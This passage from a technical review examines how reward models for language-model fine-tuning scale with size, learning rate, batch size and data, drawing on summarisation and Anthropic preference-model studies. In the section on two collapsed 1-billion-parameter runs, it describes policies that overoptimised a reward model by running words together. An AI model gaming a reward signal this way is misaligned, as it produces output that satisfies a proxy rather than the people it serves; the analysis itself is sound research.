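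The researchers also tested these two models on specially constructed pairs. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model ranked the original higher 93% of the time and the larger model 97%. Another test added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, ranked the summary without the question higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the larger model. More than 60% of the posts in the dataset come from two relationship forums, where such a question often belongs in the summary, and the smaller model had apparently learned to favor summaries with the question even where it didn't fit. The larger model did worse at ranking a post's title above the same title written twice, doing so only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller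 model.

Length was another cue. On pairs of summaries written by the team's 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the smaller reward model agreed with the labellers 57.4% of the time and picked the longer summary 62.0% of the time. For the larger reward model, the figures were 62.3% and 59.8%. These pairs were hard for people too, since labellers agreed with one another on only about 60% of them.

### Three sizes, four seeds and one learning rate

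Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training four seeds at each size. They used the settings described in the first section at every size, with a learning rate that started at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and fell along a cosine curve. They chose a single rate so that others could reproduce the recipe without searching for one.

The initial weights of the score head came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.022. If those numbers have a typical size of 1, the scores before training vary by about 1. The 2020 paper gives 1/(d + 1) instead, which Huang and colleagues call a typo after checking the original code. But the paper may be giving the variance, which is usually the second number in the notation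 for a normal distribution, and in that case the two versions agree.

The table gives the share of validation pairs on which the preferred summary got the higher score, averaged over the four seeds.

| Validation pairs | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Reddit pairs | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| News articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Strongest preferences | 69.4% | 75.1% | 78.0% |
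| Weakest preferences | 57.2% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Labelling batch 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Labelling batch 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |

The row for strong preferences is a simple average of levels 1 and 9 on the labellers' nine-point scale, and the row for weak preferences is a simple average of levels 4 and 6. The 2020 labellers used the scale to mark which of two summaries they thought was better and how sure they were. Levels 1 and 9 are strong preferences for opposite summaries, and levels 4 and 6 are near-ties, which explains the high accuracy at both ends of the scale. Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their models did so well at level 1 because they took it to mean very low confidence.

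The score rose by 2.8 points per doubling from 1 to 2.8 billion parameters (1.49 doublings), by 1.5 per doubling in the second step, and by 2.2 per doubling over both steps together. The 2020 figure of 1.8 lies between the rates for the two steps. If it had held throughout, the 1-billion-parameter model would have scored about 64.2%, roughly 1.4 points more than it did. That shortfall is several times the spread between seeds, but it is far from a collapse.

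The gain per doubling also depends on how strong the preferences are. Over the whole range, it was 3.1 points on the strongest preferences and only 0.5 on the weakest. Two studies with different mixtures of easy and hard pairs would therefore report different gains even if their models were equally good. The validation pairs here were unusually varied, with 241 combinations of summary sources compared with 47 in the training pairs.

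### What the smallest model failed to learn

The four small reward models averaged 62.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so none of them can have ended near chance. Guessing gives 50%, and one labeller agrees with another about 72% of the time. The 1-billion-parameter model therefore had roughly 58% of a labeller's advantage over guessing, and the largest model had 86%. This comparison is rough because the 72% comes from the training pairs.

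The exception is batch 11, where the smallest model scored 50.8% with a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, so every seed failed in the same way. Bad labels can't be the reason, because the largest model reached 65.3% on the same pairs. But the smallest model beat both of the others on batch 13, and a model that had simply learned less of everything would have trailed on both batches. It seems more likely that the smallest model relied on a cue that works well in one batch and not at all in another, perhaps length or a request for advice, as in the 2020 tests. This is a guess, because the published table doesn't break the batches down by length.

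The smallest model differs from the others in more than size. In 2020, the tuned learning rate at 1.3 billion parameters was five times the rate that Huang and colleagues used at 1 billion. The rates for the largest models were much closer, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ in 2020 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in Huang and colleagues' study. How far a run can move a model's weights is roughly proportional to the initial learning rate times the number of updates. By that measure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model received 86% as much training as its tuned counterpart, and the 1-billion-parameter model only 29%.

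The score head shows how little movement this was. AdamW rarely shifts a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, and the cosine curve halves the average rate. Over 1,451 updates, a weight in the head could move by about

1,451 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ × ½ ≈ 0.002,

which is a tenth of its typical starting value. The head therefore stayed close to its random starting point, and the layers below had to adapt to it. At the rate that Stiennon's team chose for 1.3 billion parameters, the limit over their 1,000 or so updates is about a third of the starting value. A wider network adds up more of these small movements in every score, so the same rate changes its output more. That may be why the larger model needed a lower rate in 2020.

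The reward models started from networks already trained to write summaries by imitating human ones. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for this earlier stage too. Stiennon and colleagues had chosen 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.3 billion parameters and 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ at 6.7 billion, so the smallest model was again furthest from the tuned value. The best rates may differ between the two studies because they used different pretrained networks. Still, a poor learning rate could account for a shortfall as small as 1.4 points. Training the same 1-billion-parameter model at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ would test this with little compute.

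### Did it learn a different preference?

Huang and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the 1-billion-parameter model had captured a different set of preferences, contrary to those of GPT-3.5. They had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs as the reward models and counted how often each model agreed with it. Agreement was 76.7% for the largest model, 72.6% for the middle one, and "close to 0.4" for the smallest. The gap they give between the smallest and middle models implies an exact figure of 37.3%.

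A model that had learned nothing would agree with GPT-3.5 half the time, so 37.3% means that the two systematically chose opposite answers. This is hard to reconcile with the model's 62.8% agreement with people. Suppose GPT-3.5 matched the human labels on 70% of the pairs. If its errors were unrelated to the reward model's, the two would agree on

0.628 × 0.70 + 0.372 × 0.30 ≈ 55%

of pairs. To bring that down to 37.3%, the reward model would have to match people on only 50% of the pairs that GPT-3.5 got right, and on more than 90% of those it got wrong. Assuming 65% instead of 70% for GPT-3.5 changes the last figure to 86%. And if GPT-3.5 matched people on more than 74.5% of the pairs, the two published figures could not both be true of the same pairs.

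Comparing the reward models with each other leads to a similar difficulty. The smallest model disagreed with GPT-3.5 on 62.7% of pairs and the largest on 23.3%, so the two must have disagreed with each other on at least 39.4% of pairs and agreed on at most 61%. In 2020, the reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters agreed with each other on 71% to 79% of Reddit pairs, depending on which policy wrote the summaries.

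The smallest model might have relied on a cue that GPT-3.5 disliked, or the pairs given to GPT-3.5 might have been an unrepresentative sample. A simpler possibility is that someone swapped the two answers when processing the results for this size. The true agreement would then be 62.7%, which fits below the larger models' 72.6% and 76.7%. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but Huang and colleagues released all their reward models, so anyone could repeat the comparison. They do not seem to have revised the figure, as the preprint record shows only one submission, dated 24 March 2024.

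The accuracy on news articles is also evidence against a contrary preference. These reward models were trained only on Reddit summaries, yet the smallest was about as accurate on news (62.7%) as on Reddit (62.8%), so what it had learned carried over to another kind of text and to people's judgements of it. Its accuracy on news varied more between seeds than the largest model's, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points compared with 0.3.

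### Two policies that ran words together

The most visible failure came later, when Huang and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy of the same size. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies were overoptimised, as described in the first section, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these summaries begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

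With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from these two policies' rewards, but their penalised reward was higher than in the other runs. The smallest reward model's scores on the validation pairs had a standard deviation of 1.66, so the second policy's text must have scored high enough to more than offset a penalty of two and a half standard deviations. The human comparisons presumably contained few summaries without spaces, so the reward model had little data from which to learn that they are bad.

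The 2020 experiments had used the same β, and their 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at a divergence of only 18. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately pushed policies further against an earlier reward model of the same size, human preference first rose and then fell, until higher-scoring summaries were worse. Gao and colleagues later fitted curves with the same shape. So even a well-tuned reward model of about this size fails if a policy moves far enough. The question for the reproduction is why two runs moved so far under a penalty that had been sufficient before.

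The smallest reward model could still improve a policy. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, describes a run that used the released 1-billion-parameter reward model to train a new policy of the same size. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the new policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model it started from. A reward model whose preferences opposed those of a capable judge should have made the summaries worse. But if half of all such runs collapse, one success is unsurprising, so this result doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

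It is also unclear how much of the collapse was caused by the reward model. The policies that collapsed were the smallest in the study, and small policies may drift more easily. Huang and colleagues always paired a policy with a reward model of equal size. Training the 1-billion-parameter policy against the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, and the 6.9-billion-parameter policy against the 1-billion-parameter reward model, would separate the two causes.

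### The same network without a score head

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It uses the same pairwise loss, but the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer and π₀ the probability before training. This implicit reward can rank validation pairs just as a score head can. Huang and colleagues compared the two at all three sizes and with four seeds, using the same data in the same order, the same learning rate and the same batch size. The implicit reward was less accurate in every case.

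One reason they suggest is that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do what a score head does with one output. With β at 0.05, reaching a margin of ln 3 (75% confidence) requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The preferred summaries have a median length of 32 tokens, so if all the change came from a preferred summary of that length, the policy would have to roughly double the probability of each token, on average.

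Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, extended the comparison, using the same Reddit data and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They added an intermediate version that scores an answer by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, without dividing by the starting probabilities. The score head was the most accurate on validation pairs, followed by the intermediate version and then DPO. They trained the two token-based versions with larger batches and a tenth of the score head's learning rate, because they had found that DPO worked much better with a low rate. Huang and colleagues found the same gap with identical settings, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain it.

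Swamy and colleagues also proved that if reward models and policies can express the same set of scoring functions, both methods have the same best solution, assuming perfect optimisation. In their experiments, the reward model and policy started from the same trained network and differed by one added linear layer. They suggest that a simple judge of summaries is easier to learn from the data than a policy that writes good ones. A network's failure to rank pairs therefore doesn't prove that it has too few parameters, because the same network may do better with a score head.

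### Later runs on Reddit summaries

The reward models of Swamy and colleagues also come closest to a second reproduction. They were trained with the same learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 64, with three seeds per size. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model's size made little or no difference to how often GPT-4o preferred the chosen summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear benefit.

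This suggests that 1.4 billion parameters are enough for the task even at the low learning rate, and that the trouble in the earlier reproduction was specific to its smallest network, but the test could easily have missed a difference. The policies generated their candidate summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a language model choose its most likely words nearly every time. The candidates were therefore very similar, and even an excellent judge could gain little by choosing among them. With 600 test posts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. And best-of-n only selects from text the policy already writes, so it can't show whether a policy trained against the 1.4-billion-parameter model would start leaving out the spaces.

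*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used the same task with simulated labels and newer small models. It trained Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion, again matching the size of each reward model to its policy and training for one epoch on the summaries. The smaller model in each family learned from the labels of an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The larger ones learned from GPT-4.1 Nano's labels, because the experimenters needed a judge more capable than the reward model being trained. Size and labeller therefore changed together within each family, so this design can't isolate the effect of size either.

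## Anthropic's preference models and the jump between millions and billions of parameters

Anthropic trained reward models, which it calls preference models, in seven sizes on its own conversations and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Accuracy rose smoothly with size on the conversations, but on the summaries it changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, although the model sizes and training recipe were the same for both.

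### Seven sizes and three stages of training

The seven networks have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table, which adds about 34 million parameters to the smallest network (512 for each of 65,536 tokens).

Paid crowdworkers supplied the comparisons by chatting with a language model that offered two answers at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, which the reward models learned to score lower. The main dataset has 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, and it excludes pairs for which the worker had only the weakest preference. The labels are still noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only 63% of a sample of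 about 320 comparisons, though Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was harder than the rest.

Every network first learned to predict text, training on 400 billion tokens. It then trained on millions of comparisons from public websites at a tenth of the original learning rate, and finally on the crowdworkers' comparisons at a hundredth of the original rate. Each stage was a single pass through the data.

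A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored far below 50% on red-teaming pairs, and vice versa. These models had learned a preference, but it favored the wrong answer on the other kind of pair, because the more helpful answer to a harmful request is usually the more harmful one. Smaller models were worse at learning both preferences. When Bai and colleagues gave red-teaming pairs ten times their normal weight in the loss, the 13-million-parameter model lost 7.4% in helpfulness accuracy, while the 52-billion-parameter model lost only 1.5%.

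### A formula with no minimum size

For helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted held-out accuracy with

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/(8 × 10⁴)),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they write that log(64) is about 4.2, which is true of the natural logarithm. In base 10 it would be 1.8.

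With 80,000 comparisons the last term is zero, and a network of 100 million parameters should reach

0.72 + 0.007 × ln(0.001) ≈ 0.72 − 0.048 = 0.672,

or about 67%. The same sum gives 66% for the smallest of the seven networks and 71.5% for the largest, so making the network 4,000 times larger adds less than six points.

To find the size at which accuracy falls to 50%, set the left side to 0.50. Then

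ln(P/10¹¹) = −0.22/0.007 ≈ −31.4, so P ≈ 0.002.

That is two thousandths of a parameter. The formula predicts a score of 54% for a network with one parameter and 65% for one with 3 million, although the two networks below that size in Gao and colleagues' experiment ended near chance. The formula describes the sizes that Anthropic trained and has no term for a minimum size, so extending it to smaller networks can't locate one. This is also a reason to distrust the line for Reddit summaries in the previous section, which crosses 50% near 3 million parameters only because it is almost four times as steep.

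By the formula, each doubling of parameters adds 0.5 points of accuracy and each doubling of data adds 1.0, so doubling the data helps as much as making the network 4.4 times larger. Stiennon and colleagues found that size mattered more than data on summaries. The gain from doubling data is nearly the same in the two studies (1.0 and 1.1 points), so they differ in how much size helps. Bai and colleagues read the effect of data from learning curves within a single pass, where a point with fewer comparisons also had fewer updates. This mixes the effect of data with the effect of training longer, a problem that also affects the 2026 law for the number of comparisons.

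*Helping or Herding?* reports an experiment at Google that allows a rough check of the formula. The experiment trained reward models on 22,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using T5, a different family of language models. At 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, the formula gives 65.8%, 66.7% and 67.6%. The measured accuracies were 0.9 to 1.8 points higher, which is close for a different architecture and a quarter of the data. The T5 models gained 2.5 points from the smallest to the largest. The formula gives a gain of 1.8 points with natural logarithms and 0.8 with base 10, so the result also favours the natural logarithm.

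### The jump on Reddit summaries

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on the Reddit comparisons and could not find a simple formula for the results. They place a change in behaviour between 200 million and 13 billion parameters in one passage, and between a few hundred million and a few billion in another. Only two of their networks, with 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters, lie strictly inside the wider range. They show the learning curves but list no accuracies, and they mention no repeat runs with other seeds. The change in behaviour does not necessarily mean that the smaller networks failed to train.

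Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had seen earlier signs of something similar in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where they trained models of the same seven sizes on summaries, everyday reasoning and ethical judgements. Larger models always reached a lower loss, but on some datasets the improvement seemed to speed up at hundreds of millions of parameters. On summaries, the predicted probabilities were very well calibrated at every size except the smallest.

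Bai and colleagues guess that the jump may have occurred because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. Presumably a judge much weaker than the writer would miss the flaws in its text. But in OpenAI's records of about 64,700 training comparisons, only 7% include a summary from the 6.7-billion-parameter model. That model wrote less than 4% of the individual summaries, while models with 750 million or 1.3 billion parameters wrote 74% and people wrote 22%. Anthropic used a larger version of the dataset, with about 93,000 comparisons. Even if every comparison missing from OpenAI's records included a summary from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the share of comparisons with one would be only 36%.

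One could adjust the guess to fit these figures, since 750 million and 1.3 billion both fall in the range where the change occurred. The guess is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own conversations. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote nearly all of the answers in them, yet judges thousands of times smaller learned to rank those answers, and accuracy rose smoothly.

The Google experiment also covers the sizes at which Anthropic's curves changed. Its T5 models were trained on each kind of data separately, and the first three rows average 25 reward models per size:

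| T5 reward model | Reddit summaries | Anthropic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| 11 billion (one run) | 79.5% | 71.5% |

Size helps more on summaries than on conversations, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic. From 220 million to 3 billion parameters, summary scores rise gradually, by 1.9 points per doubling at first and then by 1.1. The standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 0.8 points, so a large jump would have been easy to see. The last row shows a jump of eight points on summaries but only 2.3 on helpfulness. However, it comes from a single run of a public model whose pretraining differed from that of the three smaller models, which the Google team pretrained itself.

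### What could have caused it

Judging summaries may require distinctions that small networks can't make. A fluent summary can misreport the post, and finding the error means checking a few dozen tokens against several hundred. A small network might get many pairs right from length or wording alone, and a network just large enough to compare each summary with the post would then improve on all the remaining pairs at once. If there is a size threshold for noticing such details, OpenAI's tests suggest it is probably below 1.3 billion parameters. When labellers improved summaries with small edits, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version about 80% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 83%, compared with roughly 85% for people. One could test this explanation by dividing the held-out pairs by whether the longer summary is the better one. If harder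 distinctions cause the jump, it should be largest on pairs where the shorter summary is better.

Another possible explanation is that small networks lack knowledge that larger ones gained in pretraining. Each network was trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 31,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 8 for the largest, so any gap in knowledge is more likely to come from the small networks' limited capacity than from a shortage of text. An experimenter could separate knowledge from size by saving one network at several points in pretraining and turning each snapshot into a reward model. If accuracy jumped partway through, knowledge would be the better explanation, since the parameter count would not have changed. The jump at 11 billion parameters in the T5 results can't separate the two, because size and pretraining changed together.

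The learning rate could also be responsible. Stiennon and colleagues tuned it to 7.5% of the peak pretraining rate for 1.3 billion parameters and 4.2% for 6.7 billion. Anthropic used 1% for every size, but kept the rate constant and made about twice as many updates. Measured by the average fraction multiplied by the number of updates, Anthropic's networks trained about as much as OpenAI's tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model, but only half as much as its 1.3-billion-parameter model. This comparison is rough, since the two companies' pretraining rates may have differed and Anthropic's networks had already trained on other comparisons. Still, a fixed fraction could have left the smaller networks undertrained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives some support for this. During development, it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for reward models with 8 billion parameters and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for smaller ones, though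 the final runs used a single rate with very large batches.

The jump most likely has a combination of causes, such as a recipe that undertrains small networks and a task on which undertraining does more harm. A bad learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the same recipe produced no jump on the helpfulness data. The summaries alone can't explain it either, because the T5 results were gradual. Retraining the seven sizes on summaries, with several learning rates and seeds for each, would show how much of the jump remains.

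### Practice on forum votes

The middle stage of Anthropic's recipe, preference model pre-training, was meant to reduce the number of human comparisons needed. Askell and colleagues took 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and used votes to decide which of each pair was better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, with the edited version treated as better. *WorldPM* later trained on far more forum votes.

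For Stack Exchange, Askell and colleagues scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one point if the person who asked had accepted it. An answer with seven upvotes therefore scored 3, or 4 if accepted. They got better results than by training on these rankings directly when they attached a label, "good" or "bad", to each text and trained the network to score the correctly labelled copy above the wrongly labelled one. With 500 comparisons from the final task, this raised accuracy by about 5 points over training on rankings, and with 5,000 by about 2. They think that a network trained on rankings has to unlearn the forum's order before it can learn a new one, and a small test with made-up symbols supported this explanation.

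Networks that used only the pairwise loss in the middle stage usually did worse on later tasks than networks that skipped the stage, so the team had to add the ordinary language-modelling loss on the better text of each pair. They suspect that without it the networks learned trivial features such as length and word frequency.

With these changes, the extra stage made large networks learn faster from small datasets. With 500 comparisons, it significantly improved networks above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help small ones. These results are averages over summaries, everyday reasoning and five sets of ethical questions. The large networks gained less with 5,000 comparisons. A caption in the paper mentions similar benefits for "smaller models" than the 52-billion-parameter one, which is consistent with these results if it refers to models with a few billion parameters.

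This pattern might have contributed to the jump. If a training stage helps only networks above 1 billion parameters, performance will rise by an extra step near that size. OpenAI's reward models and the T5 models had no such stage, and neither study reports an abrupt change in the same range. However, the benefit was already shrinking at 5,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's training set of summaries had about 64,000. The helpfulness models also went through this stage. Repeating the summary runs without the stage would be a simple way to test whether it contributed.

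### Who gains from more data

In Bai and colleagues' formula, doubling the data produces the same gain at every network size. Shen and colleagues, whose work on label noise came up in the first section, also trained models on growing portions of their four public datasets, which contain between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The average gain was highest on a safety dataset, SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model.

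In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data, which seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' result. Label noise may explain the difference. If noise caps accuracy at 75%, a large model that reaches 72% on a small sample can gain only 3 more points, while a small model at 62% can gain 13. Gao's labels had no added noise, so accuracy had no such cap. Shen and colleagues also took their three sizes from different model families (OPT, TinyLlama and Llama 2), so the larger models may have needed less data because of better pretraining.

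Training on more comparisons of the same kind did not reliably help Shen and colleagues' models on unfamiliar material. Their RewardBench scores often stayed the same and sometimes fell. In one case, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* therefore recommends that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much better models do when trained on the full set than on 10 to 25% of it.

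*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also concluded that simply accumulating preference pairs does not bring steady improvement. It trained a reward model on each of nearly all the popular public preference datasets, and another on all of them combined, but none did as well as the model trained on its own curated mixture. More data did keep helping in the 2026 experiment of Aouad and colleagues, where a single gold model supplied the labels. Their 0.6-billion-parameter proxy needed no separate rule, even though it lies within the range where Anthropic's curves changed.

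## Failures caused by training settings, at 350 million and 175 billion parameters

At least one published failure to train a reward model of 350 million parameters looks like the result of a training setting rather than the model's small size. Anthropic's much smaller networks, of 13 and 42 million parameters, learned to rank conversations, although its results on summaries changed abruptly not far above 350 million. OpenAI decided against using a reward model of 175 billion parameters partly because it was unstable to train.

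### Two reward models built on OPT-350M

One user trained OPT-350M, a small language model that Meta released publicly, as a reward model, apparently on Anthropic's conversations, and published the results in the Hugging Face model card *reward_modeling_anthropic_hh_rm0.9_lr5e-5*. The run made a single pass through the data in about 4,600 updates of 32 pairs each, with a learning rate that started at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Over nine evaluations, held-out accuracy ranged from 54.9% to 64.05%, and the last evaluation was the highest. The validation loss was 0.6931 every time, which is the chance loss to four decimal places.

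Guessing is unlikely to produce 64% accuracy on a test set of more than about 50 pairs. The loss can still look like chance because of rounding. A loss printed as 0.6931 could be as low as 0.69305, about 0.0001 below ln 2. For small margins, the mean loss is below ln 2 by half the mean margin, so the mean margin must be less than about 0.0002. If the margins are normally distributed, 64% of them are positive when the mean is 0.36 standard deviations above zero, so the standard deviation is about 0.0005 or less. The network therefore gives the two answers in every pair almost the same score, but scores the preferred answer slightly higher in 64% of pairs.

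Large margins could produce the same two figures. If the margins had a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, 64% of them would again be positive, and the confident mistakes would raise the loss as much as the correct rankings lowered it. A histogram of the margins would distinguish the two explanations, whose spreads differ by a factor of about 3,000, but the card doesn't include one. Cancellation is very unlikely, because the two effects would have to balance to four decimal places nine times in a row while the accuracy moved by nine points.

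The 64% accuracy may also be misleading. If the evaluation code counts ties as correct and 28% of the pairs are ties, a network that guesses on the rest will score 64%. Even if the ranking is real, training missed an easy improvement. A judge that is right 64% of the time, and has 64% confidence in its choice on every pair, has a loss of 0.653. Training could have reached that loss mostly by making the scores larger.

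Noise during training may have prevented this. After the first 500 updates, the training loss averaged 0.6944, slightly above chance. That loss corresponds to margins of about 0.1 that are unrelated to the labels, roughly 200 times the spread at evaluation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training but not evaluation, could cause such a difference. If it did, enlarging the scores would have enlarged the noise along with the signal.

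Size is a poor explanation for this run, because the same OPT network learned from Anthropic's data in the experiments of Shen and colleagues.

A second card, Hugging Face's *OPT-350m reward model by DeepSpeed-Chat*, describes the same network as "very sensitive to the effective batch size". The effective batch size is the number of pairs behind each update, here 2 processors × 8 pairs × 16 rounds of accumulated gradients, or 256. That is eight times the batch in the first run, at the same learning rate. Eleven sample answers scored between −6.0 and 24.0, so the scores had not collapsed. But these answers belong to different prompts, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the model ranks answers, and the card gives no held-out accuracy or results at other batch sizes. Batch size may have caused the first failure, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the training data also differed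 between the two runs.

### How a setting can leave a network at chance

The margins help show whether the learning rate was too low or too high. If it is too low, the network barely changes, and its margins stay about as wide and random as the new score head made them. If it is too high, the early updates can overwrite what the network learned in pretraining, until it produces nearly the same hidden state for every text and the margins are close to zero. Near-identical hidden states also produce very little gradient, so further training does little to separate them.

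The first OPT run fits the second pattern. Its margins were already tiny after 500 updates. At its learning rate, a weight in the score head could have moved by at most about 0.115 over the whole run, compared with 0.002 in the summarisation reproduction, which used one low rate for every model size. But the second OPT run used the same rate as the first and did not collapse, so the learning rate alone may not explain the collapse.

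Batch size matters because the gradient from a small batch can easily point the wrong way. If a feature of the text agrees with the label in 55% of pairs, the gradient on that feature has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time in a batch of 32, but only about one time in twenty in a batch of 256. Smaller batches allow more updates from the same data, and their errors average out if each step is small enough, so lowering the learning rate often has much the same effect as enlarging the batch. Moving a training script from eight processors to one without changing anything else cuts the effective batch to an eighth but leaves the learning rate the same.

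Low numerical precision can stop a model from learning. Computers often store network weights in 16 bits to save memory, commonly in either the float16 or bfloat16 format. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.000015 apart in float16 and 0.00012 apart in bfloat16. If an update is smaller than half that gap, rounding leaves the weight unchanged. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical update would be lost in both formats, and at 5 × 10⁻⁵ it would still be lost in bfloat16. The usual remedy is to compute in 16 bits but add the updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) did.

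Rounding also affects scores. Between 1 and 2, float16 values are 0.001 apart, so two scores that differ by 0.0005 will often round to the same value and tie. However, the first OPT card lists no 16-bit setting, so any ties there probably had another cause.

The loss can also be exactly ln 2 if the code takes the score from the wrong position. In a model like OPT, two answers have identical hidden states up to the token where they diverge, so a score taken before that point is the same for both. The margin and the gradient are then exactly zero, whatever the network's size. This mistake is easy to make because texts in a batch differ in length. The software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, and the code has to find the last real token in each. The code on the second OPT card looks for the first padding token after the start of the text and takes the score just before it. A search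 from the first token could go wrong, because the card's settings allow for a padding token at the beginning.

Cutting long texts to a maximum length causes related problems. Two answers that differ only after the cut become identical inputs. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter article about testing finished reward models, describes a model for which the cut removed the end marker that the library needed to locate the score. The article also reports that many public reward models have more than one output instead of a single score. In one test, a model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, received five identical copies of one text in a batch and returned scores from −1.98 to −2.74, and the software gave no warning.

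Interconnects predicted that models with wide margins would be less sensitive to such noise, but its figures don't show this clearly. When the batch size increased from 1 to 20, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% for a strong model with a mean margin of 2.6, and from 59.0% to 60.0% for a weaker one with a mean margin of 0.8. But both margins are thousands of times larger than those in the first OPT run, where even slight numerical noise could change the ranking.

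### Why OpenAI used 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against a single 6-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable. This instability was also a problem for the value function, a second network that predicts during reinforcement learning how much reward an answer will earn, because the team initialized it from the reward model. Reinforcement learning would also have needed far more compute if both networks had 175 billion parameters. In early experiments, policies trained with 6-billion-parameter reward models were just as good.

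The paper is evidence that a bigger network can be harder to train on the same comparisons. It doesn't describe the instability or give accuracies for the largest models, so it doesn't show that runs at 175 billion parameters scored near chance. By contrast, the 6-billion-parameter model started at a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, and changing this by up to 50% made little difference, though that covers only a threefold range, from 4.5 to 13.5 × 10⁻⁶. More recent teams still search for a good learning rate. *RLBFF*, a 2025 paper on training reward models, tried three rates between 1 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for each model.

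Training for more than one epoch, however, quickly overfitted the model and visibly worsened the validation loss. At first, even a single epoch did so, because each answer appeared in several comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team initially shuffled all the pairs together, and each of those nine answers appeared in eight of them, so one epoch was more like eight passes through the text.

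Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. The network then scores each answer once, and the loss averages over all the pairs. This took much less computation, and validation accuracy and loss both improved greatly. Grouping also gave every prompt equal weight, whereas in the shuffled data a prompt with nine answers counted six times as much as a prompt with four. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of equal weighting from the effect of removing the repetition.

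With 33,000 prompts and 64 in each batch, the final recipe took only about 500 updates. To test how well the reward models generalise, the team divided its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, with three seeds. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labellers and 72.4% on those in the training set, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The standard errors of both accuracies were below one point, so no run could have been near chance.

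### A loss that taught the wrong order

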